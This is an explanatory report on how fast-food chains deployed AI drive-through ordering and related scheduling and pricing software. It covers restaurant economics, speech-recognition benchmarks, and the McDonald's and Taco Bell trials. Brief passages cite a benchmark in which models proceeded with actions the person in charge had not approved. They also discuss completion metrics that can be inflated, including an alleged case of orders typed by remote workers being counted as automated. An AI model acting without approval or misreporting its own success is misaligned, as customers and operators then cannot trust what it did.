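# What went wrong when fast-food and hotel chains deployed AI ordering, scheduling and pricing

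## Thin margins, franchising and the three kinds of software

Large restaurant and hotel chains have used software to take spoken orders at the drive-through, decide which staff work which hours, and set or suggest prices. Managers, cashiers and owners used to do this work by hand or with simpler tools, and in many places they still do. Some systems misheard customers, and others disrupted workers' weeks or drew lawsuits over prices. Chains withdrew or reworked several of them, and a few of those chains have since tried again. Much of this is easier to follow if you know how a fast-food restaurant makes money and how a contract usually divides the takings between two businesses.

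### What a restaurant spends

Fast food is part of what the trade calls limited service, where customers order and pay before they eat. The National Restaurant Association (2025), the main trade body for American restaurants, collected financial data from more than 900 restaurants and found that the median limited-service restaurant kept 4.0% of its sales as income before tax. Food, drink and labour together took 65 cents of each dollar of sales. In 2024, food and soft drinks accounted for 32.4% of sales (National Restaurant Association, *Restaurant operators kept food cost ratios in check in 2024*, 2025) and wages and benefits for 31.7% (National Restaurant Association, *Elevated labor costs had a significant impact on restaurant profitability in 2024*). Rent, utilities, supplies, card fees, marketing and any franchise fees come out of the remaining 35 cents.

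Because margins are so thin, small differences in staffing matter a great deal. Limited-service operators who made a profit in 2024 spent a median of 30.0% of sales on labour, and those who made a loss spent 34.1%. The gap is about as large as the median profit margin. It does not prove that overstaffing caused the losses, because weak sales raise labour's share even when the wage bill is much the same. An owner looking for a few more points of margin will still look at the wage bill early.

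The median margin at limited-service restaurants fell from 6.0% in 2019 to 4.0% now, according to Technomic (2026), a restaurant research and consulting firm. The National Restaurant Association's *Elevated costs continue to pressure restaurant profitability* (2026) estimates that total expenses at an average restaurant rose 36% between 2019 and 2026, with average hourly earnings up 41% and wholesale food prices up 35%. Menu prices rose 36% over roughly the same period, but 42% of operators said their restaurant was not profitable in 2025.

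These figures come from an association that campaigns for its members, so a second source is useful. McDonald's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its legally required annual report, shows that company-run restaurants spent 31.0% of sales on food and paper, 30.0% on payroll and benefits, and 24.3% on premises and other running costs. The food and labour shares are close to the association's medians. The remaining 14.7% is larger than the association's equivalent, but head-office costs have not been deducted from it. In the United States the remainder was 11.6%, down from 15.2% two years earlier.

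### The drive-through

About 43% of American fast-food orders come through the drive-through, worth about $140 billion a year, according to the market-research firm Circana, cited in The Hustle's *Buckle up*. McDonald's has nearly 29,000 drive-throughs worldwide, and more than 95% of its American restaurants have one. During the pandemic, drive-throughs brought in about 70% of sales in the company's top markets, according to McDonald's *Driven to Succeed*. Takeaway, drive-through and delivery rose from 76% of limited-service traffic in 2019 to 83% in 2024, according to the National Restaurant Association's *Takeout, drive-thru, delivery are more popular than ever*.

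The slowest step in a drive-through lane sets its pace. If that step takes 60 seconds per car, a single lane can serve at most 60 cars an hour; at 50 seconds it can serve 72. On a quiet afternoon the saved ten seconds are worth little, because nobody is waiting. At lunch or dinner they could mean a dozen extra sales an hour, provided the kitchen keeps up. Order-taking is also hardest during the rush, when one worker wearing a headset takes orders from a line of cars and repeats them back over road noise. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) ranks this as the hardest job in a Taco Bell at dinner time.

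The best-known regular measurements of drive-thru service come from mystery shoppers, people whom a research firm pays to pose as customers. Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) covers 165 such visits to each of 13 American chains in June and July 2026. The average visit lasted 5 minutes 24 seconds, raised by a minority of very slow ones. Half finished in under 4 minutes 25 seconds, while the slowest tenth took almost ten minutes or longer. Satisfaction was 84.9% for visits over ten minutes, against 93.8% overall. Chick-fil-A was the slowest chain, at just over seven minutes, but 98% of its visits satisfied the shopper, so speed is only part of what determines satisfaction.

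The same shoppers found that 89.3% of orders were accurate, meaning that every item and every change was right. If a restaurant gets each item right 98% of the time and mistakes are independent, only about 90% of five-item orders will be entirely right (0.98⁵). Special requests caused the most errors, with 43% of the inaccurate orders involving a customisation that the restaurant got wrong. Customers often notice a mistake too late, as did one shopper who asked for fries and discovered after driving away that the restaurant had supplied coleslaw.

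At a chain's volume, small rates turn into large counts. Software takes 1.1 million drive-through orders a month at the sister burger chains Checkers and Rally's, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). Each percentage point of error at that volume is 11,000 wrong orders a month. If the two chains merely matched the Intouch average, they would get nearly 118,000 wrong. (That is only an illustration of scale, since their own accuracy may be better or worse.)

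On a $10 order, the median limited-service restaurant spends $3.24 on food and keeps 40 cents before tax, so remaking the whole order uses up the average profit on eight others. Most mistakes involve one item and cost less than that to fix, but the owner loses more if a missing sauce drives away a regular customer.

### Who owns the restaurant

Independent businesses called franchisees own most restaurants in the well-known fast-food chains. The franchisor is the company that owns the brand and the system for running the restaurants. Each franchisee runs one or more restaurants under that brand and pays the franchisor a share of sales. McDonald's had 13,706 restaurants in the United States at the end of 2025, and franchisees ran 95% of them.

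In the usual McDonald's arrangement, the company owns the land and building or holds a long lease on them. The franchisee commits for about 20 years, pays for the equipment, signs, seating and décor, employs the staff, and sets wages, shifts and menu prices. McDonald's collects rent and a royalty, both largely a percentage of sales, with a minimum rent. In 2025 it took in $10.4 billion in rent and $6.0 billion in royalties worldwide.

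The disclosure document that McDonald's gives prospective franchisees helps show how this looks from the owner's side. It contains model accounts for 2023 at several levels of sales, up to $3.4 million a year, a little below the franchised median of $3.8 million. The accounts stop before rent and royalty, because rents vary widely from site to site. A rough figure for both comes from the company's filing, which shows that its American franchisees sold $49.9 billion of food in 2023 and paid it $7.2 billion, or 14.4% of sales.

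| A franchised US McDonald's, 2023 | Dollars | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3,400,000 | 100% |
| Cost of sales (chiefly food) | 963,000 | 28.3% |
| Labour, advertising, utilities, insurance and other running costs | 1,534,000 | 45.1% |
| Left before rent and royalty | 903,000 | 26.6% |
| Rent and royalty at the national average rate | about 488,000 | 14.4% |
| Left before depreciation, interest and income tax | about 415,000 | 12.2% |

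The last line is what the owner has left before paying interest on the loan that bought the business and replacing worn-out equipment, so profit is lower. An owner whose rent is well above average may have much less even before those expenses.

The table also shows why a franchisor, which earns from sales, and a franchisee, who earns from profit, can want different things from the same software. If a new system cuts the owner's labour cost by one percentage point of sales, the owner gains $34,000 a year and McDonald's gains nothing directly, since neither rent nor royalty depends on wages. If a system brings in $100,000 of extra sales, McDonald's receives about $14,000 at the average rate, whether or not the owner makes any money on those sales after paying for the food, staff and software. Sales and profit often move together, and a franchisor whose owners go broke will not do well for long,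 but the two parties' interests can conflict, most sharply over menu prices.

Choosing technology is also separate from paying for it. The brand owner tends to choose the point-of-sale system, the till software that records orders and payments and sends orders to the kitchen. A chain wants a single system because its apps, loyalty schemes and menu boards all have to connect to it. McDonald's plans to put the same software in all its restaurants. It will also deploy ArchIQ, which takes drive-through orders, tracks stock and weighs bags before they leave the window, starting its American rollout in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026).

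Franchisees bear much of the cost. McDonald's revenue from franchisees' technology fees and, to a lesser extent, brand licensing grew from $316 million in 2023 to $647 million in 2025. The company says it does not design the fees to make a profit, but they are a running cost for franchisees whether or not the software saves any labour.

Franchisees have some power here. McDonald's lists among its business risks that they may be unwilling or unable to invest in major initiatives. They also keep the right to set prices, though the company now assesses how they use its pricing tools. Restaurant Business' *McDonald's is making value part of its franchise standards* reports that scores on such standards help decide which franchisees may expand or renew.

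### The three systems

An **automated order taker** is software that listens to a drive-through customer, replies in a synthetic voice and enters the order in the point-of-sale system. It has to turn noisy speech into words, match them to that restaurant's menu items and the changes customers can make to them, and ask for missing details, such as the size of a drink. If it gets stuck, a worker in the restaurant or at a remote site takes over. Taco Bell had such systems in more than 890 drive-throughs by October 2026. The software appeals to restaurant owners because it frees the worker on the headset to do something else. Brand owners may want it for the extra sales, since it can suggest an addition or upgrade on every visit. In the Intouch study, customers heard such a suggestion on only about half of all visits.

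**Scheduling software** forecasts customer demand, calculates how many staff are needed and assigns shifts. If past sales suggest 80 orders between noon and one o'clock, and the restaurant expects each worker to handle 16 orders an hour, the program calculates that it needs five people. It then tries to fill the shift with available workers at the lowest cost the rules allow. A manager can usually change the result. Technomic argues that restaurants now need predictive analytics and real-time adjustment instead of fixed schedules. This is a fair description of what owners want, but each real-time adjustment also changes somebody's working day. Hotels use the same kind of program to schedule housekeepers and front-desk staff, based on room bookings instead of food sales.

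**Pricing software** estimates how customers will respond to different prices and proposes or sets one. In fast food it commonly makes a price recommendation, a suggested price for one item at one restaurant, which the owner may accept or reject. McDonald's offers its American franchisees such a tool, and *McDonald's sued over AI tool that recommends prices to US franchisees* (Durbin, 2026) reports that it became the subject of a federal antitrust lawsuit in October 2026. Dynamic pricing changes prices over short periods in response to demand, the time of day or other conditions. Personalised pricing offers individual customers different prices or discounts based on data about them, often through an app. Hotels have long used dynamic pricing, changing the rate as the date approaches and the hotel fills, because an empty room earns nothing once the night is over.

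Companies and their critics call ordering, scheduling and pricing software AI, but the three often work differently. Many automated order takers now rely on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Scheduling and pricing software is often ordinary forecasting and optimisation: a statistical model predicts demand, and a second program searches for the schedule or price that scores best against a target. Airlines and hotels used such methods decades before today's language models. An order taker can misunderstand what a customer said, whereas a scheduling program can work exactly as its buyer intended and still send a worker home unpaid, because its target included labour cost but not the worker's need to pay rent. The cases that follow therefore specify which kind of software was involved.

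## How automated drive-through ordering works and where it fails

A driver might say, "Two cheeseburgers, one with no onions, medium fries, actually make that large, and a Coke," while a passenger talks on the phone and a lorry idles in the next lane. Most workers with a headset would cope with this. An automated order taker has to detect the car, capture the sound, remove the noise, turn speech into text, judge when the driver has finished, match the words to the menu, confirm the order and enter it in the point-of-sale system. Each step relies on the output of the one before, so an early mistake can reach the kitchen.

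### From the speaker post to a line of text

Automated ordering starts when a sensor detects a car. *Contextual Restaurant Ordering System* (Coleman and Loukas, 2019), a patent application from the company Novo Labs, describes a system that identifies a vehicle in the ordering area and then begins an automated conversation. If the sensor misses a car, the driver waits in silence, but customers seem to like the automated greeting. For *Conversational AI Agents in Drive-Thrus* (2025), De Jong, Min and Lai visited three restaurants that were trying out an order taker from Google, their employer, and interviewed 47 customers and 18 staff. Customers mentioned a shorter wait at the speaker, since the system can greet them while staff are busy with other orders.

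The microphone then picks up everything near it, including the engine, the radio, the passengers and sometimes the customer in the next lane. The hardware is often old. The patent *System and method for drive through order processing*, by Wadwalkar, Grindstaff and colleagues, proposes a circuit board that connects a restaurant's existing drive-through equipment to computers running speech models. Software next tries to separate the customer's voice from the other sounds. Intel's *Conversational AI Powers Drive-Thru* credits the ordering supplier Hi Auto with a system that does this.

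Engine noise is easier for a speech recogniser to handle than other people's voices because it sounds nothing like speech. When the research institute SRI tested its recogniser on the recordings in the *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (2018), the recogniser did worst on those with other people talking in the background.

Overlapping voices still cause errors. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on short audio scenes with two or three speakers. In 96 of the English scenes, a background voice gives the fact needed to answer correctly. When that voice was 8 decibels louder than the foreground speech, human listeners identified the fact 98.5% of the time and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5%. When it was 8 decibels quieter, both identified it about 16% of the time. The gap was therefore widest when the voice was easy to hear,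 as it is when a passenger calls out an order over the driver. At the quietest level, Gemini acknowledged only 6% of its misses and usually gave some other answer.

The software also has to detect when nobody is talking to it, such as when a family discusses what to order in front of the speaker. Xiong and colleagues tested a similar situation by cutting some scenes off while people were still speaking to each other, so the right response was silence. Gemini 3.1 Pro replied anyway in 21.5% of the English scenes, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a close second on the main test, did so in 48.2%.

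Software that listened only to the driver would miss the parts of an order that passengers give. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes interruptions that help with the customer's request from those the software should ignore. "Hers is without cheese" from the back seat belongs in the order, but "turn the radio down" does not. A child who asks for ice cream is a harder case, because the driver has not agreed to pay for it. The freely downloadable models that Xiong and colleagues tested went ahead with an action 28.6% of the time when the person in charge had neither approved nor refused it.

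A speech recogniser then turns the cleaned sound into text. Menu names are a common cause of failure because many are rare or invented. For *StarDrinks* (2026), Zanon Boito, Brun and colleagues asked 32 native English speakers to order coffee-shop drinks aloud and ran 255 usable recordings through Whisper, a widely used recogniser. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words against the number spoken, was 9.2%. One customer's "tall strawberry yogurt" came out as "a tool to roll over your gut". The speakers were sitting at computers, without the engine noise of a drive-through. A chain can cut such errors by adapting the recogniser to its menu, but must update it as the menu changes.

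### Pauses and changes of mind

The software has to judge when the driver has finished speaking. The simplest method is a timer that treats, say, half a second of silence as the end of the driver's turn. Drivers pause for longer than that to read the menu board or consult passengers in the back seat.

*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems on 30 sentences with 1.5 seconds of silence inserted in the middle. A system with a half-second silence timer interrupted every sentence. Three commercial voice models did better. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime waited through 87% of the pauses, its GPT-Live through 77% and Google's Gemini Live through 46%. These results were partly due to a slow connection. According to its server's clock, GPT-Live started speaking during 28 of the 30 pauses, but a delay of about 1.5 seconds meant that most of those interruptions reached the listener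 after the sentence was over. All the audio was synthetic speech without background noise, so a real drive-through lane should be harder.

Lengthening the timer from half a second to two seconds would cover the pauses in that test. If an order takes six exchanges, though, it would also add nine seconds per car, nearly all of the ten-second saving that lets a busy lane serve 72 cars an hour instead of 60. Regulars in the Google study had instead learned to name one item at a time and pause after each so that the system would log it. This works, but it makes customers do part of the order taker's job.

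When a customer says "medium fries, actually make that large", the software has to replace the first size rather than add a second portion. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well voice systems carried out 100 recorded spoken requests, on subjects such as flights and refunds. When speakers changed their minds mid-sentence, GPT-Realtime succeeded 58.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a chain of separate programs (a recogniser, a language model and a synthetic voice). The test had only about twenty such requests, and many needed several linked actions, so ordering fries should be easier. The gap was much smaller on ordinary hesitations, where GPT-Realtime succeeded 70% of the time and the chain 60%. One likely reason the chain did so much worse on corrections is that a timer can split the sentence at the pause, so "medium fries" goes through as a finished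 order before the correction arrives.

### Matching words to the menu

The system then has to turn the text into a list of menu items. Older systems use a fixed list of intents, the kinds of request that the designers foresaw, such as adding an item, removing one or asking for the total. Each intent has blanks for the item, size and quantity. The patent *Voice-based order processing* (2021) describes a system that sorts a customer's words into commands, nouns for menu items, adjectives and prepositions for changes to them, and exclamations that confirm the order. *Automating Fast-Food Orders at the Drive-Thru* (Cyrus, 2022) describes a system from the company Vistry that compared the customer's words with the text of the menu.

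This design fails when customers use phrasing that nobody wrote a rule for. In the order above, "one with no onions" applies to one of two burgers, but a simple rule that attaches each change to the last item named would take the onions off both. However, the system can output only what is in its lists. When nothing fits, it asks again or calls a worker, which is tedious, but at least everyone can see that something has gone wrong.

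A language model takes the transcript and the menu and returns a structured order, so developers don't have to write a rule for each phrasing. It can also follow a customer who switches from English to Spanish mid-order, as PYMNTS describes at Checkers and Rally's. Zanon Boito and colleagues tested this design by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, their drink transcripts and a list of every drink and option. It got 60.0% of whole orders right, and 84.3% when they added three worked examples to its instructions.

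The score rose only to 87.1% when the test was repeated with transcripts that people had corrected by hand. Mishearing therefore explains about three percentage points of the failures, and the other thirteen arose after the software had the right words. Newer models should do better than GPT-4o, but a chain that invests only in better microphones may be addressing the smaller source of errors.

Language models also make mistakes that are harder to spot. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o was guessing its way past some bad transcripts. Guessing helps when "grande iced decaf" arrives as "grand eyes decaf", since only one drink is a sensible match. When the transcript is about rolling over your gut, a guess can easily produce a valid order for the wrong item. Forcing the model to answer in the right format does not prevent this. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, the best downloadable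 model returned a correctly formatted answer at least 99% of the time but passed 34% of the English scenes.

### Confirmation, the till and sold-out items

Reading the order back gives the customer a chance to catch these errors. In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) tested such checks with simulated phone callers who gave details such as names, dates and email addresses. The voice systems chose when to check a detail in half the calls, and followed a set routine of spelling, reading back, correcting and confirming in the other half. The routine raised the share of tasks that succeeded in all three test conditions (ordinary, noisy and full of interruptions) by 14 to 31 percentage points, but added 21 to 28 seconds to each call.

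When the systems decided on their own to verify a detail they had got wrong, they corrected it only 24% to 37% of the time. Often they repeated the error or replaced it with a new one.

An extra 25 seconds per car is too long for a drive-through, because a lane that serves 60 cars an hour at 60 seconds each would serve only 42 at 85 seconds. Reading back a burger order can take less time, since nothing needs spelling out. A screen at the speaker adds even less, because the driver can read it while talking. Google's pilot had one that displayed a transcript of the conversation. But the driver has to look at the screen and pay some attention to catch an error such as "cheeseburger x2" with the onions missing from both.

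The confirmed order then goes into the point-of-sale system and on to the kitchen. In Intel's *Lee's Famous Reinvents the Drive-Thru*, Hi Auto's order taker connects to the restaurant's existing headsets and point-of-sale system, so orders appear on the kitchen displays as usual. Here the software can choose the right command and still fill in the wrong details. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) cites a system that scored 82.5% for choosing the right command but got the whole command exactly right only 33.0% of the time. It also found that only 13 of 91 evaluations of voice systems checked what the software had done in the outside system or in its log of actions. A restaurant can do the equivalent check by comparing the point-of-sale record with a recording of what the customer asked for.

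Better speech recognition cannot stop an automated system from selling items that are unavailable. The system has the menu, but unless it is connected to the restaurant's stock records, it will keep selling milkshakes after the machine has broken. Staff in the Google pilot had to interrupt to tell customers that something was out of stock. McDonald's ArchIQ both takes orders and tracks stock, so it could prevent this if the two functions share data.

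Systems that run all the steps together fail more often than the error rate of any one step suggests. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems on 278 customer-service tasks and gave the same tasks in typed form to a text model. The text model completed 85%. The voice systems completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. The tasks included changing flights and disputing bills, which are much harder than ordering lunch, and the voice models dated from December 2025 to February 2026. The percentages do not predict how many burger orders will go wrong, but they indicate how much performance can drop when customers speak instead of typing.

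### Order accuracy and unassisted completion

**Order accuracy**, which the mystery shoppers measured, is the share of orders that are right in every detail. **Unassisted completion rate** is the share of orders that the software finishes without a worker stepping in. A system can have a high completion rate and low accuracy, because a wrong order still counts as complete if no one notices the mistake.

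Order accuracy falls quickly as orders get longer. If each item is right with probability *p* and mistakes are independent, an order of *n* items is completely right with probability *pⁿ*, as in the earlier five-item example, 0.98⁵.

| Accuracy per item | One item | Three items | Five items | Eight items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| 98% | 98% | 94% | 90% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 66% |

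If a supplier advertises 95% accuracy, the share of five-item orders with a mistake could be one in twenty if the supplier is counting correct orders, or nearly one in four if it is counting correct items.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is only approximately true. A loud engine can spoil several items in the same order, so errors cluster and more orders are fully right than the formula predicts. The drink orders in *StarDrinks* had about eight details each, and the system got 97.4% of individual details right. The formula predicts that about 81% of orders would be fully right, but 84.3% were. Ray and Barres found a larger gap. With 75% of individual details right, the formula predicts that 42% of three-detail calls would be fully right, but 53% were.

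The unassisted completion rate determines how often staff have to step in. A restaurant that takes 500 orders a day, with 14% needing help, has 70 staff interventions. In a lunch hour with 60 cars, that is about eight, or one every seven minutes, and each one pulls somebody away from another job. Hi Auto argues on its website that a system with less than 90% unassisted completion is worse than no automation, because unplanned interruptions are more stressful than taking every order. The company has an interest in that threshold, since it reports 93% for its own system. The argument still has some merit, because a worker called to the headset every seven minutes can't plan around the job the way someone who takes every order can.

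A chain can raise its completion rate by having its software pass fewer orders to workers. Suppose the restaurant with 70 interventions a day adjusts its system so that only ten orders reach a worker. Unassisted completion rises from 86% to 98%. If the software gets half of the other 60 orders wrong, and a worker would have got them right, the restaurant makes 30 more wrong orders a day and its order accuracy drops by six percentage points. PYMNTS reports that orders needing crew help at Checkers and Rally's have halved since January 2026. That helps the crew, but it does not show whether customers get the right food more often.

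The definition also depends on who counts as a worker. Hi Auto describes a hybrid design in which remote workers step in when the software's confidence is low. If a supplier counts only interventions by the restaurant's own crew, an order typed in entirely by a remote worker looks automated. The American securities regulator alleged something close to this about the supplier Presto, according to Cooley PubCo, a law-firm blog. Anyone comparing two completion rates needs to know whether each counts interventions by remote staff.

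### Order limits and the handover to a person

Some unreasonable orders get through even when the system recognises every word correctly. WIRED recounts that a Taco Bell customer asked for 18,000 cups of water to try to break the system. The request was clear, and water was on the menu. A few lines of ordinary code between the language model and the till can block such an order.

A quantity limit is the simplest safeguard. The list of options in *StarDrinks* allows between one and twelve of each drink, and Xiong and colleagues gave every number in their software commands a permitted range. The limit works best as a hard rule in the ordering program, because a language model told to keep quantities sensible may not always do so. It should also apply to the running total, because a system that misunderstands "no, stop" as a request for more can otherwise keep adding ten boxes at a time, with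 each addition within the limit.

A **plausibility check** compares the order with what the restaurant normally sells. A customer may really want pickles in a milkshake, so the system should ask ("Did you want pickles in the milkshake?") rather than refuse. A **price alert** sends any order above a set total to a worker before the kitchen starts on it. This would catch a $300 order of burgers but probably not the 18,000 cups of water, because restaurants often give water away, so a chain needs both checks. They would add little work. If they flagged 1% of orders at the restaurant with 500 orders a day, workers would have to step in five more times a day, on top of the existing 70.

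The last safeguard is an easy way to reach a person. In the Google pilot, crew members listened to orders on their headsets and could step in by switching on the microphone. The screen told customers they could ask for a crew member at any time, and those de Jong and colleagues interviewed valued this highly. White Castle also lets customers ask for a human at any point. Hi Auto's system at Lee's Famous Recipe Chicken automatically switches to an employee when a customer asks an unrelated question or wants something not on the menu.

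Customers seem to care more about how the handover to a worker goes than whether one happens. De Jong and colleagues deliberately interviewed people who had struggled to complete their orders, and found that most were still satisfied if a worker stepped in promptly. The unhappy ones tended to be those who had to repeat their order or start again. A worker taking over therefore needs to see what the software has already entered and carry on from there. Someone also has to be listening, or the software has to alert a worker. Crew members gave understaffed night shifts as a reason for wanting the system, but during those shifts there may be nobody free to respond.

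## Voice ordering at McDonald's, Taco Bell and Wendy's

McDonald's, Taco Bell and Wendy's have all used automated order takers in their drive-throughs. McDonald's ended its first test in 2024 and began another in 2026 with a new supplier. Taco Bell's technology chief voiced doubts about the software in August 2025, after a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water, but the chain has since added it to almost 400 more restaurants. Wendy's planned a large expansion for 2025, but how much of it happened is unclear. Chick-fil-A has ruled out using such software.

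The table gives the number of American restaurants with an automated order taker, where a figure exists.

| Year | McDonald's | Taco Bell | Wendy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 10 (June) | – | – |
| 2024 | More than 100 (June), none after July | More than 100 (July) | 36 (October) |
| 2025 | – | More than 500 (August) | About 100 |
| 2026 | 5 (June) | More than 890 (July) | In use, number unknown |

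### McDonald's and IBM

In September 2019 McDonald's (2019) announced that it was buying Apprente, a two-year-old Californian company whose voice software was meant to handle long orders in several languages and accents. McDonald's had already tried the software in its test restaurants and expected it to make ordering faster, simpler and more accurate. It turned Apprente's staff into an internal group called McD Tech Labs.

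By June 2021 McDonald's voice-ordering software was taking orders at about ten drive-throughs around Chicago. Ruggless (2021) reported in *McDonald's tests automated drive-thru order-taking in Chicago area* that Chris Kempczinski, the chief executive, told investors it could handle about four-fifths of orders and was about 85% accurate. Kempczinski said that expanding from ten restaurants to 14,000 would mean dealing with many more promotions, menus, dialects and kinds of weather. He expected voice ordering in drive-throughs within five years, but not within one.

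Workers listening in also kept the software from finishing enough orders, because they took over at the first question or pause. McDonald's trained them not to step in. That was a reasonable way to find out what the software could do alone, but it also raises the share of orders completed without help, whether or not the food is right. Workers trained to hold back may do so even when the software has misheard an order.

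Kempczinski also told the investors that McDonald's did not want to own such technology for long. It would buy a company, speed up its work and then hand it to a partner who could expand it. Four months later, in a deal that McDonald's (2021) announced jointly with IBM, it sold McD Tech Labs to IBM, which took on the work of adding languages, dialects and menu variations. The sale made McDonald's a customer for software it had owned, and Restaurant Dive saw it as part of a wider move from owning technology to outsourcing it.

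The mistakes became widely known in 2023. Fortune (2023) described videos with tens of thousands of views, including one by a customer who gave up and drove away. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* describes another in which the software kept adding Chicken McNuggets while the people in the car laughed and asked it to stop. The total reached 260, according to WIRED. Other customers got nine sweet teas, ice cream with ketchup and butter, or items from a nearby car's order.

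The software added a neighbour's order because it failed to separate one voice from another, and in the McNuggets video it failed to act on a correction. Some of the most embarrassing errors were also the easiest to prevent. A limit on the running total would have stopped the McNuggets order long before 260, however the software interpreted the word "stop", and a plausibility check would have caught the ketchup on the ice cream.

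The videos are poor evidence of how often the system failed. According to The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*, which mostly promotes the supplier Hi Auto, Hi Auto's software takes more than 100 million drive-through orders a year at about 1,000 restaurants, or roughly 270 per restaurant per day. At that rate, 100 McDonald's restaurants would take 27,000 orders a day. Software that got 99% of them right would still get 270 wrong, and a few of those customers would film the mistakes.

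In June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees that it was ending its test of IBM's voice ordering system and would switch the system off by 26 July. By then more than 100 American restaurants had it, about 1% of the total. Mason Smoot, chief restaurant officer of McDonald's USA, wrote in an email that there had been successes but the company wanted to explore voice ordering "more broadly". Morris (2024), in *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*, also quotes a statement that the IBM work had given McDonald's confidence in voice ordering. The company promised to decide on a future system by the end of 2024.

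IBM defended the product as fast and accurate in demanding conditions and said it was in talks and pilots with other chains. McDonald's told franchisees that IBM "remains a trusted partner" and that it would keep using other IBM products, according to *McDonald's pulls AI ordering from drive-thrus* (Tulfo, 2024).

By McDonald's account, it was changing suppliers. The most likely reason is poor performance. Unnamed people familiar with the technology told CNBC that it struggled with accents and dialects. Kempczinski had worried about dialects in 2021, and handling them was part of the job McDonald's gave IBM. If McDonald's had been happy with the results, it would probably have expanded the system beyond 1% of its restaurants in three years. It also had an alternative, because it had signed a multi-year agreement with Google Cloud in December 2023 that covered the use of generative AI in restaurants.

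A commercial motive is harder to rule out because the companies disclosed so little. McDonald's declined to comment on accuracy, and IBM did not immediately answer ABC News's questions about specific problems. Morris found it unclear whether the test had sped up service, one of its goals. Without figures for accuracy, speed and cost, outsiders cannot tell whether the system worked too poorly or worked tolerably but was not worth the money.

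### Archy, the second attempt

McDonald's announced its new test in June 2026, at its worldwide convention in Las Vegas. The Washington Times (2026) reported that five American restaurants were trying a voice assistant called Archy. It is part of ArchIQ, a system McDonald's developed with Google that also monitors kitchen equipment. Almost exactly five years earlier, when ten restaurants had voice ordering, Kempczinski had forecast that it would come to the drive-through within five years.

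Archy takes orders in English and Spanish, and McDonald's says its accuracy is above 90%, according to *Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026). It is separate from the pricing tool over which the company is being sued. *McDonald's tests AI drive-through system in US* (Ellichipuram, 2026) describes a video of Archy at work, posted by a franchise owner in the trial. The software greets the customer, takes the order, pauses over changes and special requests, and puts the finished order and its price on a screen. The video came from the owner, and one successful order doesn't establish a success rate.

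The test is in the Chicago area, where McDonald's ran its first trial, according to Techlicious. At 270 orders a day each, five restaurants would take about 40,000 orders a month, enough to measure accuracy in Chicago to within a fraction of a percentage point. The test won't reveal much about how the new AI handles the way customers talk elsewhere, which seems to have hurt the IBM system. *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*, an opinion column in Restaurant Business, makes a similar point about McDonald's, which has restaurants in New York City, rural Iowa and Montana and on the Texas border.

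The same column describes a commercial risk that better software would not remove. Many Americans worry about AI taking jobs, and a robot at the speaker could make McDonald's look as if it were cutting staff even if it weren't. The robot would also replace a friendly exchange with a worker while the company is trying to improve its hospitality. Kempczinski says customers should not have to choose between hospitality and speed, and McDonald's expects the software to free workers to look after them.

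Archy was still in testing on 1 October 2026, when Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026) described it as part of an $8.5 billion modernisation plan. ArchIQ's American rollout is due to begin in 2027, so McDonald's has little time to try the voice in other regions first.

### Taco Bell

Taco Bell, which is owned by Yum Brands, began working in 2023 with Omilia, a voice-software company based in Athens. By the end of July 2024 the software was taking orders at more than 100 restaurants in 13 states, and Yum said it would reach hundreds by the end of that year, according to Morris (2024), in *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide*. Yum announced this days after the deadline for McDonald's to switch its system off. Yum cited more than two years of testing and said the software had improved accuracy, waiting times and profits.

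In August 2025, when Taco Bell had voice-ordering software in more than 500 drive-throughs, clips of its failures went viral. BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* describes one in which a man's order for 18,000 waters seemed to crash the system. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1274*, the software reportedly stalled and staff had to step in. In another clip, viewed more than 21.5 million times, a man orders a large Mountain Dew and the software keeps asking what he will drink with it.

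Jalopnik's *18,000 Waters In One Order Causes Taco Bell To Pause AI Drive-Through* treats both clips as trolling, but the Mountain Dew case looks like an ordinary failure. The water order was a prank that did little damage, and a quantity limit would have stopped it. Such a limit would not have helped the Mountain Dew customer, who wanted one drink that the software either did not record or did not recognise as a drink. His case is more worrying because customers who behave normally are the ones who matter to a restaurant.

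Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that month about the voice ordering software's problems: "Sometimes it lets me down, but sometimes it really surprises me." He thought people were sometimes better at taking orders, particularly when a restaurant was busy. Taco Bell would coach its teams on when to use the software, when to monitor it and when to step in.

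This concession was significant because the rush is when faster ordering brings in extra sales. The software may still help a thinly staffed night shift, but the benefit is much smaller than that of a faster lunch hour.

Monitoring reduces the benefit further. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru*, a textbook publisher's summary of the 2025 press coverage, reports that employees were listening to nearly every order. Customers who raised their voices at the software were sometimes surprised when a worker broke in and said they had been listening all along. A worker who is listening can do some other tasks but must stay near the headset.

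Taco Bell pointed out that the system had successfully processed two million orders. That is a small number for a chain of this size, since 500 restaurants taking 270 orders a day each would reach it in about 15 days. Some of the restaurants were probably new to the system, others may have had it switched off for part of the day, and the count may leave out orders where staff had to step in. Any of these would make the figure a weak basis for judging how well the software handled normal trade.

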